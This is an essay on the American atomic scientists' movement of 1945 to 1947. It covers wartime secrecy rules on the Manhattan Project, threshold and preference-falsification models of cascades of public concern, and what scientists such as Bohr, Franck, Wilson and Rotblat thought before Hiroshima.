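# The atomic scientists' movement of 1945 to 1947 as a cascade of expert public concern

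## The wartime bomb project and its rules of silence

The atomic scientists' movement was the organized public activity of American atomic scientists from August 1945 to late 1947. Its members had helped to build the first atomic bombs in secret during the Second World War. After the United States dropped two of those bombs on Japan, they founded associations, lobbied Congress for civilian control of atomic energy and warned the public about a nuclear arms race. Before August 1945 they had said nothing in public about the bomb, partly because of law and Army regulation and partly because of their own judgment. Whether each scientist who spoke out made it easier for the next to do so depends partly on why they had been silent.

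### The project, its sites and its people

The Manhattan Project was the American program that produced the bombs, with British and Canadian help. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) found in the project's personnel records that employment peaked at 125,310 in mid-1944. Because turnover was constant, the total over the war was probably about half a million people, or one American in every 250. Most of them built or ran factories. Wellerstein gives no separate figure for scientists, and the nearest substitute is the laboratories' staff totals.

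The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago (a cover name; it was known as the Met Lab) opened in early 1942 to find out whether a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible. Its staff produced one that December, then worked on reactors and on the chemistry of plutonium, an artificial element that can fuel a bomb. The laboratory had about 2,000 people at its peak in July 1944, including support staff.

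Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, consisted mainly of huge plants that separated the rare, explosive form of uranium from the common one. Its research site, Clinton Laboratories, had a reactor and a pilot plant for plutonium. Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, remembers moving to Oak Ridge in 1943 as a young chemist, and compares the town, with its dirt streets and wooden sidewalks, to a film set for a Western. The Clinton scientists belonged to a wider Metallurgical Project of more than 5,000 people, including 2,000 in Chicago. Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium on an industrial scale, and most of its workers were builders, engineers and plant operators. At Los Alamos, on an isolated mesa in New Mexico, physicists designed and assembled the bombs. Wellerstein puts the contractor staff at Los Alamos at a couple of thousand at most. By August 1945 the Army had also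 posted some 1,800 technically trained soldiers there.

Six people recur in the story. Most of their posts are listed in the American Institute of Physics directory *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations*. Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who became a brigadier general on taking the job, ran the whole project from September 1942. Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate in physics, directed the Metallurgical Project from Chicago. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley, directed Los Alamos. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at the Met Lab, thought of the nuclear chain reaction at a London traffic light in 1933. In 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take atomic energy seriously. James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, headed the Met Lab's chemists and later served as one of Compton's associate directors. Eugene Rabinowitch,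 a Russian-born chemist at the Met Lab, wrote up his colleagues' discussions of what the bomb would mean after the war.

### The rules

Physicists were the first to ask for silence. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history that the government released in August 1945, traces the early efforts to restrict publication to a small group of foreign-born physicists around Szilard. Their American colleagues rejected the idea at first, but the war in Europe changed their minds. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a committee of the National Research Council persuaded most of them during 1940 to withhold papers on uranium fission.

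Government secrecy went much further. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* reproduces the March 1942 note in which Roosevelt approved the Army's involvement and asked for "absolute secrecy". A letter from the month before describes how the Navy had refused Compton a security clearance because he had signed some petitions over the years that it thought too radical. Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's wartime research office, overruled the Navy, arguing that a physicist who already knew about fission was safer inside the project, under an oath of secrecy and under observation, than outside it. Bush added that if a bomb came within reach, it might be wise to do the same with "practically every physicist in the country".

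Scientists on the project worked under compartmentalization, the rule that nobody should know more than the job required. Groves called it "the very heart of security". District regulations required managers to divide employees into small teams and forbade each team to inspect or discuss the work of the others. Officials split up blueprints and spread orders for raw materials over several suppliers. They gave workers at one Oak Ridge plant a plausible but false account of what they were making. Many employees learned what they had been working on from the radio news of Hiroshima, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Such ignorance was more typical of the factories than of the laboratories. Gest dismisses as "ridiculous mythology" the claim that only a few top scientists, engineers and officers knew what the project was for. Most of the scientists who later spoke out had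 kept silent for reasons other than ignorance.

Groves guarded contact between sites more closely than anything else. In June 1943 he agreed with Compton and Oppenheimer on what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other. The agreement named the people who could exchange information, allowed only data that would help the work at both sites, and excluded production reactors, weapons and timetables. The Nuclear Museum notes that for the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago in person, and that nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Talk inside Los Alamos was fairly free because Oppenheimer had won an exception that let scientists from different groups meet at weekly colloquia. In 1945 the Army cut off all telephone calls to Los Alamos from Chicago and Oak Ridge, which Szilard took as a sign that a test was near.

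The Army also tried to limit talk within Chicago. Byers, a physicist, reports in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (2002) that the Army ordered the younger scientists there to meet only in twos and threes. They held seminars anyway, but John Simpson, one of the young physicists, later recalled that he had no idea Franck and Szilard were already deeply involved in the same questions.

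The regulations were backed by the Espionage Act of 1917, which made it a crime to pass defense information to people with no right to it. It is hard to tell how often officers threatened scientists with the act. One recorded case concerns Oppenheimer, whose friends and relatives included Communists and former Communists. In June 1943 Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, advised Groves to brief Oppenheimer on "the Espionage Act and its ramifications" and to assign him bodyguards who would also monitor him. Groves still ordered Oppenheimer's clearance the next month, because the project could not do without him.

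Less prominent people had less protection. When investigators identified suspected spies at Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory, the laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted some into harmless posts where it could watch them. Wellerstein points out that young scientists at Los Alamos also needed draft deferments. A man who lost his job there could presumably have lost his deferment, though this is an inference, and the Berkeley dismissals concerned espionage, a far graver matter than airing an opinion.

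Security agents accompanied Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence almost everywhere, and other agents worked undercover as hotel clerks, painters and gamblers. Aftergood (2014), citing the Army's own history, reports more than 1,500 leak investigations. Most of the leaks came from carelessness or ignorance.

A scientist who did want to address the public would have struggled to find a way. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos from late 1943. That June, the Office of Censorship had asked every editor and broadcaster in the country not to mention atomic energy or certain elements, including uranium and plutonium. The request was voluntary, but project staff checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for slips, and the authorities moved quickly to get offending stories withdrawn.

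Congress was hardly a better audience, since a physicist who wrote to his congressman would, in nearly every case, have been revealing the project's existence. Officials briefed only seven congressional leaders during 1944, and those seven helped keep the project secret from the rest. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel of Michigan threatened to oppose the project's funds and make public the rumors he had heard. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and another congressman talked him out of it by promising him a visit to some of the installations.

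Scientists complained about the secrecy rules, some loudly. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month because he found the policy "morbidly depressing". Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. But Condon and Szilard were complaining that the rules hindered the work, not asking to tell the public. In September 1945, Franck regretted the waste of talent and time but conceded that the Army's officers had been "unrelenting" and had needed to be.

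### The reasons scientists gave themselves

Fear of a German bomb was the main reason scientists accepted the rules. Nuclear fission was a German discovery, and several of the project's leading scientists were refugees who knew the physicists still working in Germany. Szilard had pressed for the American effort because of that danger. The danger seemed plausible to those inside the project, and in early 1944 Allied intelligence still considered it possible that German work on a weapon was well advanced.

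Fear of a German bomb does not fully explain the silence, which continued after the fear had declined. Byers places that decline in 1943, when the war turned against Germany, and adds that nobody thought Japan had the resources to make a bomb. Yet few people at Los Alamos asked whether they should go on. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the project, was the notable exception. Richard Feynman said much later that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined. At Chicago, where the main technical problems were largely solved by 1944, people used their greater leisure to think about the postwar world, but they too kept their thoughts inside the project.

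Something besides Germany must have kept the scientists silent, then, especially after May 1945, and loyalty was part of it. Security officers could explain so little to employees that they asked them to accept secrecy on faith, out of patriotism and for the sake of the men at the front. Respect for the rules also mattered, even among people who thought the policy was mistaken. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr spent 1944 urging Roosevelt and Churchill to share the secret with other nations, including the Soviet Union, hoping to prevent an arms race. When that failed, Einstein proposed that they write on their own to leading scientists abroad. Bohr declined because wartime security forbade it.

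Some scientists also doubted that the decision was theirs to question. When Szilard asked the physicist Edward Teller to join a petition against using the bomb, Teller replied on 2 July 1945 that it was not his place to object to how the military used the weapon, and that combat use "might even be the best thing" if it convinced people that the next war would be fatal. He felt entitled to pursue only an end to secrecy about the broad issues. Teller sent a copy to Oppenheimer, his director, so the letter may not be fully candid. It does suggest that some people were waiting to start the argument until the bomb became public through its use.

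### The Interim Committee and its Scientific Panel

Until the spring of 1945, a scientist with views on atomic policy needed a personal introduction to anyone in power. Bohr reached Roosevelt through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice. In early May 1945, Stimson, with President Truman's approval, created the Interim Committee to advise on the use of the bomb and on postwar atomic policy. According to Byers, the committee had a modest name because Stimson formed it without Congress's knowledge.

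Stimson chaired the committee, with his assistant George Harrison as deputy. The other members were James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State; Ralph Bard of the Navy; William Clayton of the State Department; and the scientific administrators Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton, Arthur's brother. None of them worked in a project laboratory, so the committee had a Scientific Panel of four men who did, Arthur Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and Oppenheimer. The Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb* describes this panel as the intended connection between the scientists and the policymakers.

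The connection was narrow because all four men held senior posts in the project, so for most scientists the person who could carry an opinion upward was also their boss or their boss's peer. The committee set the questions that the panel studied. Minutes of the Interim Committee (1945) for 19 July, for instance, show it considering a memorandum by Bush and Conant that would ask the panel to study future research. Information also came down to the scientists through the panel. On 31 May the committee agreed that panel members could tell their colleagues the committee existed, and two days later Compton briefed the Met Lab's senior staff. That briefing prompted the Franck report, a secret memorandum from Chicago against a surprise attack on Japan.

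In *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues said that scientists had no "special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised. They nevertheless gave an opinion on the largest of those problems, favoring direct military use of the bomb.

The panel and the Army's chain of command were the official channels through which scientists could address the government without breaking secrecy. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, valued such channels as a means of control. In July 1945 he recommended that the Army pass the scientists' petitions on to the President. Gest quotes him as saying that this would help to confine the scientists' activities "to proper channels".

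### Timeline, May 1945 to December 1947

Most of the dates up to August 1945 come from Byers, Gest and the Department of Energy. The date of the first atomic energy bill comes from Atomic Archive's *The May-Johnson Bill*.

- **8 May 1945:** Germany surrenders.
- **9 May 1945:** The Interim Committee holds its first meeting.
- **31 May 1945:** The committee meets with its Scientific Panel and favors using the bomb without warning.
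- **2 June 1945:** Compton briefs the Met Lab's senior staff about the committee.
- **11 June 1945:** Franck and six colleagues complete their report.
- **16 June 1945:** The Scientific Panel endorses direct military use.
- **21 June 1945:** The Interim Committee confirms its advice.
- **16 July 1945:** The first atomic test takes place in New Mexico.
- **17 July 1945:** Szilard's petition to Truman reaches its final form.
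- **6 August 1945:** The United States bombs Hiroshima.
- **9 August 1945:** The United States bombs Nagasaki.
- **12 August 1945:** The government publishes the Smyth report.
- **15 August 1945:** Japan announces its surrender.
- **3 October 1945:** Truman urges quick passage of the May-Johnson bill, the War Department's plan for atomic energy.
- **November 1945:** Associations from the project's sites form the Federation of Atomic Scientists.
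- **10 December 1945:** The first issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* appears in Chicago.
- **20 December 1945:** Senator Brien McMahon introduces a rival bill for civilian control.
- **16 March 1946:** A State Department report proposes an international atomic authority.
- **14 June 1946:** Bernard Baruch presents an American plan for international control to the United Nations.
- **1 August 1946:** Truman signs the McMahon Act.
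- **30 December 1946:** The UN's atomic commission endorses the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.
- **1 January 1947:** The civilian Atomic Energy Commission takes over from the Army.
- **June 1947:** The *Bulletin* puts a clock on its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight.
- **Late 1947:** The organized campaign fades, with no international agreement in place.

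## How a cascade of public concern works, and what can be mistaken for one

In July 1945 no scientist on the project was speaking publicly about the bomb, but by November associations from its sites had formed a federation to do so. People who start speaking out so quickly may have changed their minds, or one dramatic event may have moved them all. They may also have held the same view for months, each waiting for someone else to speak first. Social scientists have studied that kind of waiting since the 1970s, mostly to explain riots and revolutions, and their models help identify evidence that would distinguish it from the other two explanations.

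### Thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, considered choices between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out of it, where what a person stands to gain or lose depends on how many others choose each. For example, the police are more likely to catch a lone rioter than one of a thousand. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join before that person expects to gain more than they lose by joining, and so joins too. People with a threshold of zero, whom Granovetter calls instigators, will riot even if nobody else does, while some people would not join under any circumstances.

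Granovetter imagines 100 people milling around a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0, the instigator, breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody else has a threshold low enough to follow, and the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter expects that newspapers would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens with a demented troublemaker among them.

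In general, let F(x) be the proportion of the group whose thresholds are at or below x, and let r(t) be the proportion that has joined by time t. Then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]. If 60 percent are rioting now, everyone with a threshold of 60 percent or less will be rioting at the next step. The riot stops growing when it reaches a proportion r for which F(r) = r, because nobody still outside has a threshold low enough to join.

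Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, but outcomes can be just as sensitive to small changes under other distributions. Granovetter also considers 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds cluster tightly around that average, about six people at most end up rioting. Once the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, even though the average is still 25. A survey of average opinion in a wartime laboratory would therefore have been a poor guide to whether its members were about to speak out.

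A threshold does not measure conviction either. Granovetter expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it, whatever they think of the cause. Similarly, a deeply worried young physicist who could lose his draft deferment could have had a higher threshold than a mildly worried professor. A person's decision also depends on who the others are. Suppose a man with a threshold of 50 percent sees 48 people out of 100 rioting. If he counts everyone equally, he stays out. But if 15 of the rioters and 5 of the bystanders are his friends, and he gives each friend double weight, he in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. Scientists who had worked side by side for two years knew one another, so they could have weighted their colleagues' choices in the same way.

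### Ten scientists

Suppose ten scientists are all privately worried about the bomb, but each will say so in public only after a certain number of the others have. Their thresholds are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Even the scientist with the lowest threshold is waiting for one other to speak, so all ten stay silent, and an outsider would think none of them was worried.

Now something makes speaking a little easier for everybody, and each threshold falls by one, to 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The scientist with a threshold of 0 speaks in the first round, and the two at 1 follow in the second. Three speakers are enough for the scientists at 2 and 3, five for those at 4 and 5, seven for those at 6 and 7, and nine for the last. The running total is 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10. This is a cascade because the initial change was small and nine of the ten would still have kept quiet if nobody else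 had spoken.

If every threshold is zero instead, all ten speak in the first round. A list of names drawn up afterwards would be the same, but there was no cascade because nobody waited for anybody else. Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people in a street put up their umbrellas at the start of a shower because they are all reacting to the rain. Granovetter adds that some pedestrians surely do look at what others are doing, but he regards the threshold model as in effect falsified where nearly all thresholds are at zero or 100 percent.

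Most real events are probably somewhere in between. The table below gives the running total of speakers when the ten original thresholds drop by different amounts, but never below zero.

| Fall in every threshold | Speakers after each round |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 |
| 2 | 3, 6, 9, 10 |
| 3 | 4, 8, 10 |
| 4 | 5, 10 |
| 9 | 10 |

Each scientist has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must speak out before he or she will. The further thresholds fall, the fewer scientists need others to speak first. After a fall of four, half of the scientists would have spoken in any case and the other half spoke only because the first half did, so neither "cascade" nor "common shock" describes the whole episode. The news of Hiroshima reached every site at about the same time, so any cascade in 1945 was in addition to a common shock.

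### Private opinion and public silence

Granovetter took people's preferences as given. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a theory of revolution around people who hide theirs. A private preference is the position a person would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference is the one the person expresses. Someone choosing between the government and the opposition weighs the social rewards of each stand against the discomfort of professing something they do not believe. In slightly simplified notation, the person sides with the opposition when

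O(S) + N(x) > G(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

Here S is the share of people the person expects to side openly with the opposition, and x runs from 0, for someone fully content with the existing order, to 1, for someone fully opposed to it. O and G are the social rewards of siding with the opposition and with the government, and each grows with the size of that camp. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as the person's public stand gets closer to their private one.

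In this model, a smaller penalty for dissent can start a revolution, just as the ten scientists spoke out after each of their thresholds fell by one. A change in expectations can also start one if enough people are already unhappy. If the original ten are all silent and a baseless rumor convinces each of them that two colleagues are about to speak, the scientists with thresholds of 1, 2 and 2 will speak. Those three are enough for the one at 3, the four of them are enough for the one at 4, and so on until all ten have spoken without any change in their thresholds.

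A change in private opinion can help make a revolution possible, but in Kuran's model it cannot start one by itself. In one of his cases, a fifth of the population already wants the new order as strongly as anyone can, but nobody says so because speaking out alone is too risky.

That result depends on assuming that everybody gets the same satisfaction from honesty. Kuran allows that a person who took immense satisfaction in it might revolt alone, and such people are likely to be the first to act in a real group. He also assumes that individuals ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is negligible, which is reasonable for one Iranian among millions but less so for a Nobel laureate speaking on a subject that few others understood.

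If each of the ten silent scientists also believes that the other nine are untroubled, the group is in what is called pluralistic ignorance. The term dates from 1932, according to Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991), which applies the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. Kuran argues that East Europeans hid their dislike of their governments and so "misled everyone, including themselves" about the chances of a successful uprising. The Iranian revolution of 1978–79 was a similar surprise. Sixteen months before the monarchy ended, a CIA study described the Shah's position as very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would put down the unrest. Hidden discontent would explain why so many people were wrong, but so would discontent that grew very late and very fast.

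People may stay silent even after pluralistic ignorance ends. Suppose that somebody polls the ten scientists in secret and tells each of them separately that all ten are worried. Each now knows what the others think but not whether the others know it, so none can count on the others to speak. Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, argued that people in this position need common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the fact, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Public ceremonies and rallies create common knowledge because the people present can see one another watching. If the ten scientists met in one room and each promised to speak if the rest did, all ten could speak the next day with their original thresholds, because each would have nine companions and nobody needs more than nine. The Army's limits on meetings and on contact between sites may therefore have kept scientists from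 forming common knowledge of their concern, as well as from learning technical secrets.

People can also learn from seeing others protest. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann (1994) studied 42 Monday demonstrations in the East German city of Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. East Germans whom the state had treated badly could not easily tell whether their experience was typical. A large turnout let onlookers infer that many others had similar experiences. Lohmann argues that the protests undermined the regime by making this hidden information public, and that they slowly died out once there was less left to reveal. If so, onlookers learn much more when a cautious person protests than when a habitual complainer does.

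The growth of the Leipzig demonstrations in 1989 resembles a cascade, but other events also encouraged people to protest. Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* puts the crowd on 4 September at around 1,200. Up to 20,000 people marched on 2 October, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 2, 1989*, and around 70,000 a week later, according to Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall*. German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)* gives an estimate of 250,000 for 23 October. Runde Ecke Leipzig attributes part of the growth in open protest to the flight of tens of thousands of East Germans to the West that summer. Lohmann cites research suggesting that the reforms of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had made protest less risky. The turnout figures alone therefore can't show how many of the 70,000 would have stayed at home if the 20,000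 had not marched the week before.

Some critics doubt the whole approach. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, points out that before an uprising nobody can tell whether people are contented or hiding their opinions, so theorists diagnose hidden dissent only afterwards. Slee also finds the assumption of safety in numbers weak, because Tiananmen Square did not become safer as it filled, and people may join large protests simply because large protests matter more. This second objection is less damaging to threshold models, which require only that people's decisions depend on how many others have joined, for whatever reason. The extreme sensitivity of Granovetter's crowd to exact thresholds may be partly an artifact, since Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior reduces it. Historians of 1945 are unusually well placed to identify hidden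 dissent, because some of the scientists put their worries into secret documents before anybody spoke in public.

### Telling the patterns apart

The ten scientists could also have spoken out because they changed their minds. Suppose none of them was worried about the bomb in June, but by October each had read and argued enough to become worried and say so. The same ten scientists would have spoken out, although none had hidden an opinion or waited for others to speak. A cascade, a common shock and a change of belief should still leave different evidence.

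| | Cascade | Common shock | Change of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | A few people speak first and others follow in rounds | Many people speak within days of the event | People speak soon after evidence or argument persuades them |
| Differences between sites | Similar sites can differ by chance, and speech spreads through contact between them | Sites that get the news together start together, with or without contact | Sites where people met the arguments earlier speak earlier |
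| Waiting for others | People hold back until others speak, and join because others have | People speak without knowing what others will do | People hold back because they are not yet convinced |
| Earlier private opinion | Worry is widespread before anyone speaks | Worry may be widespread already, or the event may create it | There is little worry until shortly before people speak |

The most direct evidence for a cascade is that people waited for others to act. A letter in which a scientist offers to sign a statement if three colleagues do would come close to recording a threshold, the number of others who must join before a person will. Such letters are rare, and a delay alone proves little. Battaglini and Palfrey note in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* that people have reason to put off joining both to see how many others take part and in the hope that others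 will do the work for them. A person may also have been obeying an order, in which case the useful evidence is what happened once the order lapsed.

Timing is weaker evidence of a cascade than it seems. A cascade after a large shock may need only two or three rounds, and if each takes a couple of days, it is over within a week. People reacting independently to the same event may also act on different days, because some take longer than others to write an article or find a hall. Granovetter suggests estimating a person's threshold from the number of people who acted earlier, but admits that this is tautological. If ten people speak out on ten successive days, this method gives them thresholds from 0 to 9, even if none of them had heard of the others.

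Granovetter describes one attempt to do better, David Dozier's 1977 dissertation on family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier used the order in which women in 18 of the villages adopted contraception to work out which kinds of women had low thresholds, then predicted adoption in the other five. His method did far better than standard ones when the women's characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. Granovetter urges caution even about the successes, because Dozier could not have measured some of those characteristics beforehand.

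Comparing sites can help because chance plays a larger part in a cascade. Granovetter imagines crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where people's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent. About 37 percent of the crowds will contain no instigator, and another 14 percent will contain one instigator but nobody ready to follow. So just over half the crowds will produce at most one rioter, even though all are drawn from the same population. If similar laboratories with little contact had behaved very differently, that would be some evidence of a cascade. If they all started within days of each other, before word could have spread between them, that would count against a cascade, at least as an explanation of how they started. But the project had only a handful of scientific sites, so a pattern among them could easily be luck.

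Persuasion can be mistaken for a cascade because it also spreads from person to person. When one scientist convinces another over lunch that the bomb requires international control, and both later speak out, the sequence looks like a cascade. But if the second would have spoken even had the first stayed silent in public, the cause was persuasion. Lohmann's demonstrators had both effects, since they showed onlookers that they would not be protesting alone and also gave them a reason to think worse of the regime.

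Evidence of earlier private opinion helps to distinguish a cascade from a change of belief, but not from a common shock, because widespread private worry is compatible with both a cascade and a common shock. What the scientists wrote before 6 August 1945 is better evidence of their earlier opinions than what they recalled afterwards. Kuran warns that after a revolution many people exaggerate their part in it and backdate their loss of faith in the old order, partly to protect themselves. Atomic scientists had less to fear, but someone who had helped to build the bomb might well have preferred to remember having had doubts.

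## What the scientists thought before Hiroshima

Papers from the time show that some of the project's scientists were worrying about a nuclear arms race more than a year before the public heard of the bomb in August 1945. It is harder to tell how many were worried, or whether they knew that others were too.

### Bohr and the Jeffries report

Niels Bohr raised concerns early and could reach people in power. He escaped from German-occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned on a visit to Los Alamos how far the American bomb project had come. According to *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024), Bohr first thought of the arms race that would follow once the Soviet Union had a bomb too. He discussed it with colleagues at such length that his ideas spread among the project's physicists.

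In 1944 Bohr put his case to Roosevelt and Churchill. In a memorandum for Roosevelt he argued that only a universal agreement could prevent a competition in atomic weapons. Governments would have to be open about their industry and even their military preparations, and they would be unlikely to accept that without a guarantee of common security. Scientists who already knew colleagues in other countries could make the first unofficial contacts. Roosevelt showed interest, but Churchill was furious, particularly about the contacts between scientists. He told his science adviser that Bohr "ought to be confined" or at least warned that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

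In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, rejecting the suggestion that they tell the world about the bomb. They also agreed in the note, which Byers quotes in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (2002), that they might use the bomb against the Japanese "after mature consideration". Bohr had approached both leaders privately and broken no rule, yet Churchill talked of locking him up. Few scientists can have known that at the time, so Churchill's anger is better evidence of the risk they would have run by speaking out than of how they saw that risk.

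In July 1944 Arthur Compton, the director at Chicago, appointed a committee to report on the postwar future of atomic energy, or "nucleonics". Its chairman was Zay Jeffries, a metallurgist from General Electric, and it submitted a 65-page report on 18 November. Seaborg (1992), *Journal of Glenn T. Seaborg*, summarizes the report at length. Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium who led a chemistry section at the Met Lab, kept no diary during the war. He assembled the journal afterwards from laboratory records and wrote it as if day by day, but his summary quotes the committee's own words in places.

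Much of the report was about peaceful uses. The committee considered reactors for ships and polar regions, radioactive tracers for medicine and sewers, and atomic explosives for destroying hurricanes. Its members also warned of an atomic blitzkrieg and called for an international administration with police powers over the means of nuclear warfare. They wanted the United States to keep its lead in nuclear research. They thought the government should continue the plutonium and uranium work, whenever the war ended, until it could judge the work's military value.

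The committee recommended that "enlightenment of public opinion" begin as soon as possible, so that people would grasp the danger to world security and be ready for the decisions ahead, but the secrecy rules made this impossible. Seven senior men, working at their director's request and not as dissidents, had thus put much of the movement's later message in writing nine months before Hiroshima. Scientists who feared an arms race could still take either side on using the bomb against Japan. Franck, one of the seven, later led the Chicago protest against a surprise attack, while Fermi, another, sat on the panel that endorsed direct military use.

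### Talk in the laboratories

Younger scientists at Chicago were discussing the same future, unaware that their seniors were too. John Simpson later recalled that the project's scientists and engineers had "grappled with the question from 1944 onward". Byers describes how they got around the Army's order to meet only in twos and threes by booking a small room with a large anteroom. While the authorized meeting took place inside, the people waiting their turn held their own discussion in the anteroom.

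Large technical meetings were evidently allowed. According to Seaborg, about forty people, including Franck, Szilard and Rabinowitch, attended a conference on plutonium chemistry on 21 November 1944, three days after the Jeffries committee submitted its report. The order to the younger scientists probably had more to do with what they wanted to discuss, or with their rank, than with the number of people meeting.

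The anteroom reduced pluralistic ignorance among the people who used it. They could see who else had come and be seen in turn, which is roughly what common knowledge requires. But junior and senior scientists still didn't know how far the other group shared their concerns. A young physicist who thought no Nobel laureate shared his worry would have had good reason to discuss it only with friends. This gap between ranks lasted until Simpson's group joined the senior discussions.

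The scientists' concerns also changed. In *Case study* (1976), an account of the ferment at the Met Lab, Alice Kimball Smith writes that concern shifted from military necessity to the ethics of combat use and postwar control in 1945, as Germany neared defeat. The Jeffries report shows that scientists were discussing postwar control earlier, but they do seem to have come late to the question of what to do with the first bombs. In *Always the target*, published by the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, Simpson and David Hawkins, Oppenheimer's special assistant at Los Alamos, say they remember no discussion of targets among scientists until well into 1945.

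In May 1943 the Military Policy Committee, which supervised the project, discussed dropping the first bomb on a concentration of Japanese ships. Its members preferred Japan to Germany partly because they thought the Japanese would be less likely to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. Hawkins said that the scientists knew nothing of this discussion. Many of them had joined the project to forestall a German bomb, and until 1945 they had little occasion to consider whether they objected to using an American one on Japan.

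Evidence from Oak Ridge is thinner. Gest remembers meetings there on the political implications of atomic energy well before the first test, and an association of scientists at Clinton Laboratories that he dates to 1944 or early 1945. If he is right, Oak Ridge scientists had an organization before Hiroshima, and the movement began earlier than is usually thought. Von Hippel says the site groups, including the one at Oak Ridge, formed after the war. Gest was writing more than forty years later and could easily have dated the association a few months too early, so von Hippel's later date seems safer. The meetings are more believable, since scientists at Clinton were organized enough by July 1945 to circulate petitions about the bomb.

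Those petitions also show disagreement. While some of the Clinton scientists asked for restraint, the chemist George Parker and a colleague, D. S. Ballantine, wrote a "counterpetition" in favor of using the bomb without warning. They complained that Szilard's petition had endangered the project's security, and predicted that the bomb would in time become an "everyday implement of war". Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, found Ballantine's name on another Clinton petition, dated 24 September 1945, which criticized General Groves for dismissing the possibility that other countries would get the bomb and for claiming that an American monopoly would guarantee victory in a future war. Ballantine may have changed his mind in the two months between the petitions, or he may equally have believed all along that the United States should use the bomb and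 could not keep a monopoly on it.

One Los Alamos scientist, in an account published by History News Network, recalled that "all of us knew just what was going on" there. People talked much less about what the work was for. The best-known exception came near the end of the war, when Robert Wilson, a young physicist who led the cyclotron group, called a meeting to discuss how "the gadget", as they called the bomb, would affect civilization. Recollections differ on the date and on how many people came. By Wilson's account, Oppenheimer advised him not to hold the meeting, then attended it and argued for finishing the bomb. Oppenheimer thought the world should know that such a weapon existed before the founders of the United Nations met in April 1945.

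Wilson found the argument convincing and went back to work. His meeting may have given worried people common knowledge of one another's concern, but the man they most respected also gave them a reason to carry on. If others in the room agreed with him, concern about the future made them keener to complete the bomb.

Joseph Rotblat drew the opposite conclusion and left the project in December 1944. The Polish physicist had come to Los Alamos with the British team because he feared a German bomb, and by the time he left it was clear to him that the Germans would not have one. He also said he had heard Groves tell a dinner party at Los Alamos that the project's new purpose was to "subdue" the Soviet Union. Von Hippel calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

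Rotblat's colleagues learned almost nothing about his views on the bomb from his departure. According to Kirstein, the authorities threatened to arrest him if he discussed those views, so he said he wanted to rejoin his family in Europe. An open resignation on principle would have been strong evidence to others at Los Alamos that they were not alone in their doubts, but the reason he gave provided no such evidence.

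Much later, in his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat explained why he thought others had stayed. The most common reason, in his experience, was scientific curiosity. People wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and would debate the bomb's use after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and meant to take up the question of its future once there was peace. Others agreed with him that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists had no scruples and were content to let other people decide.

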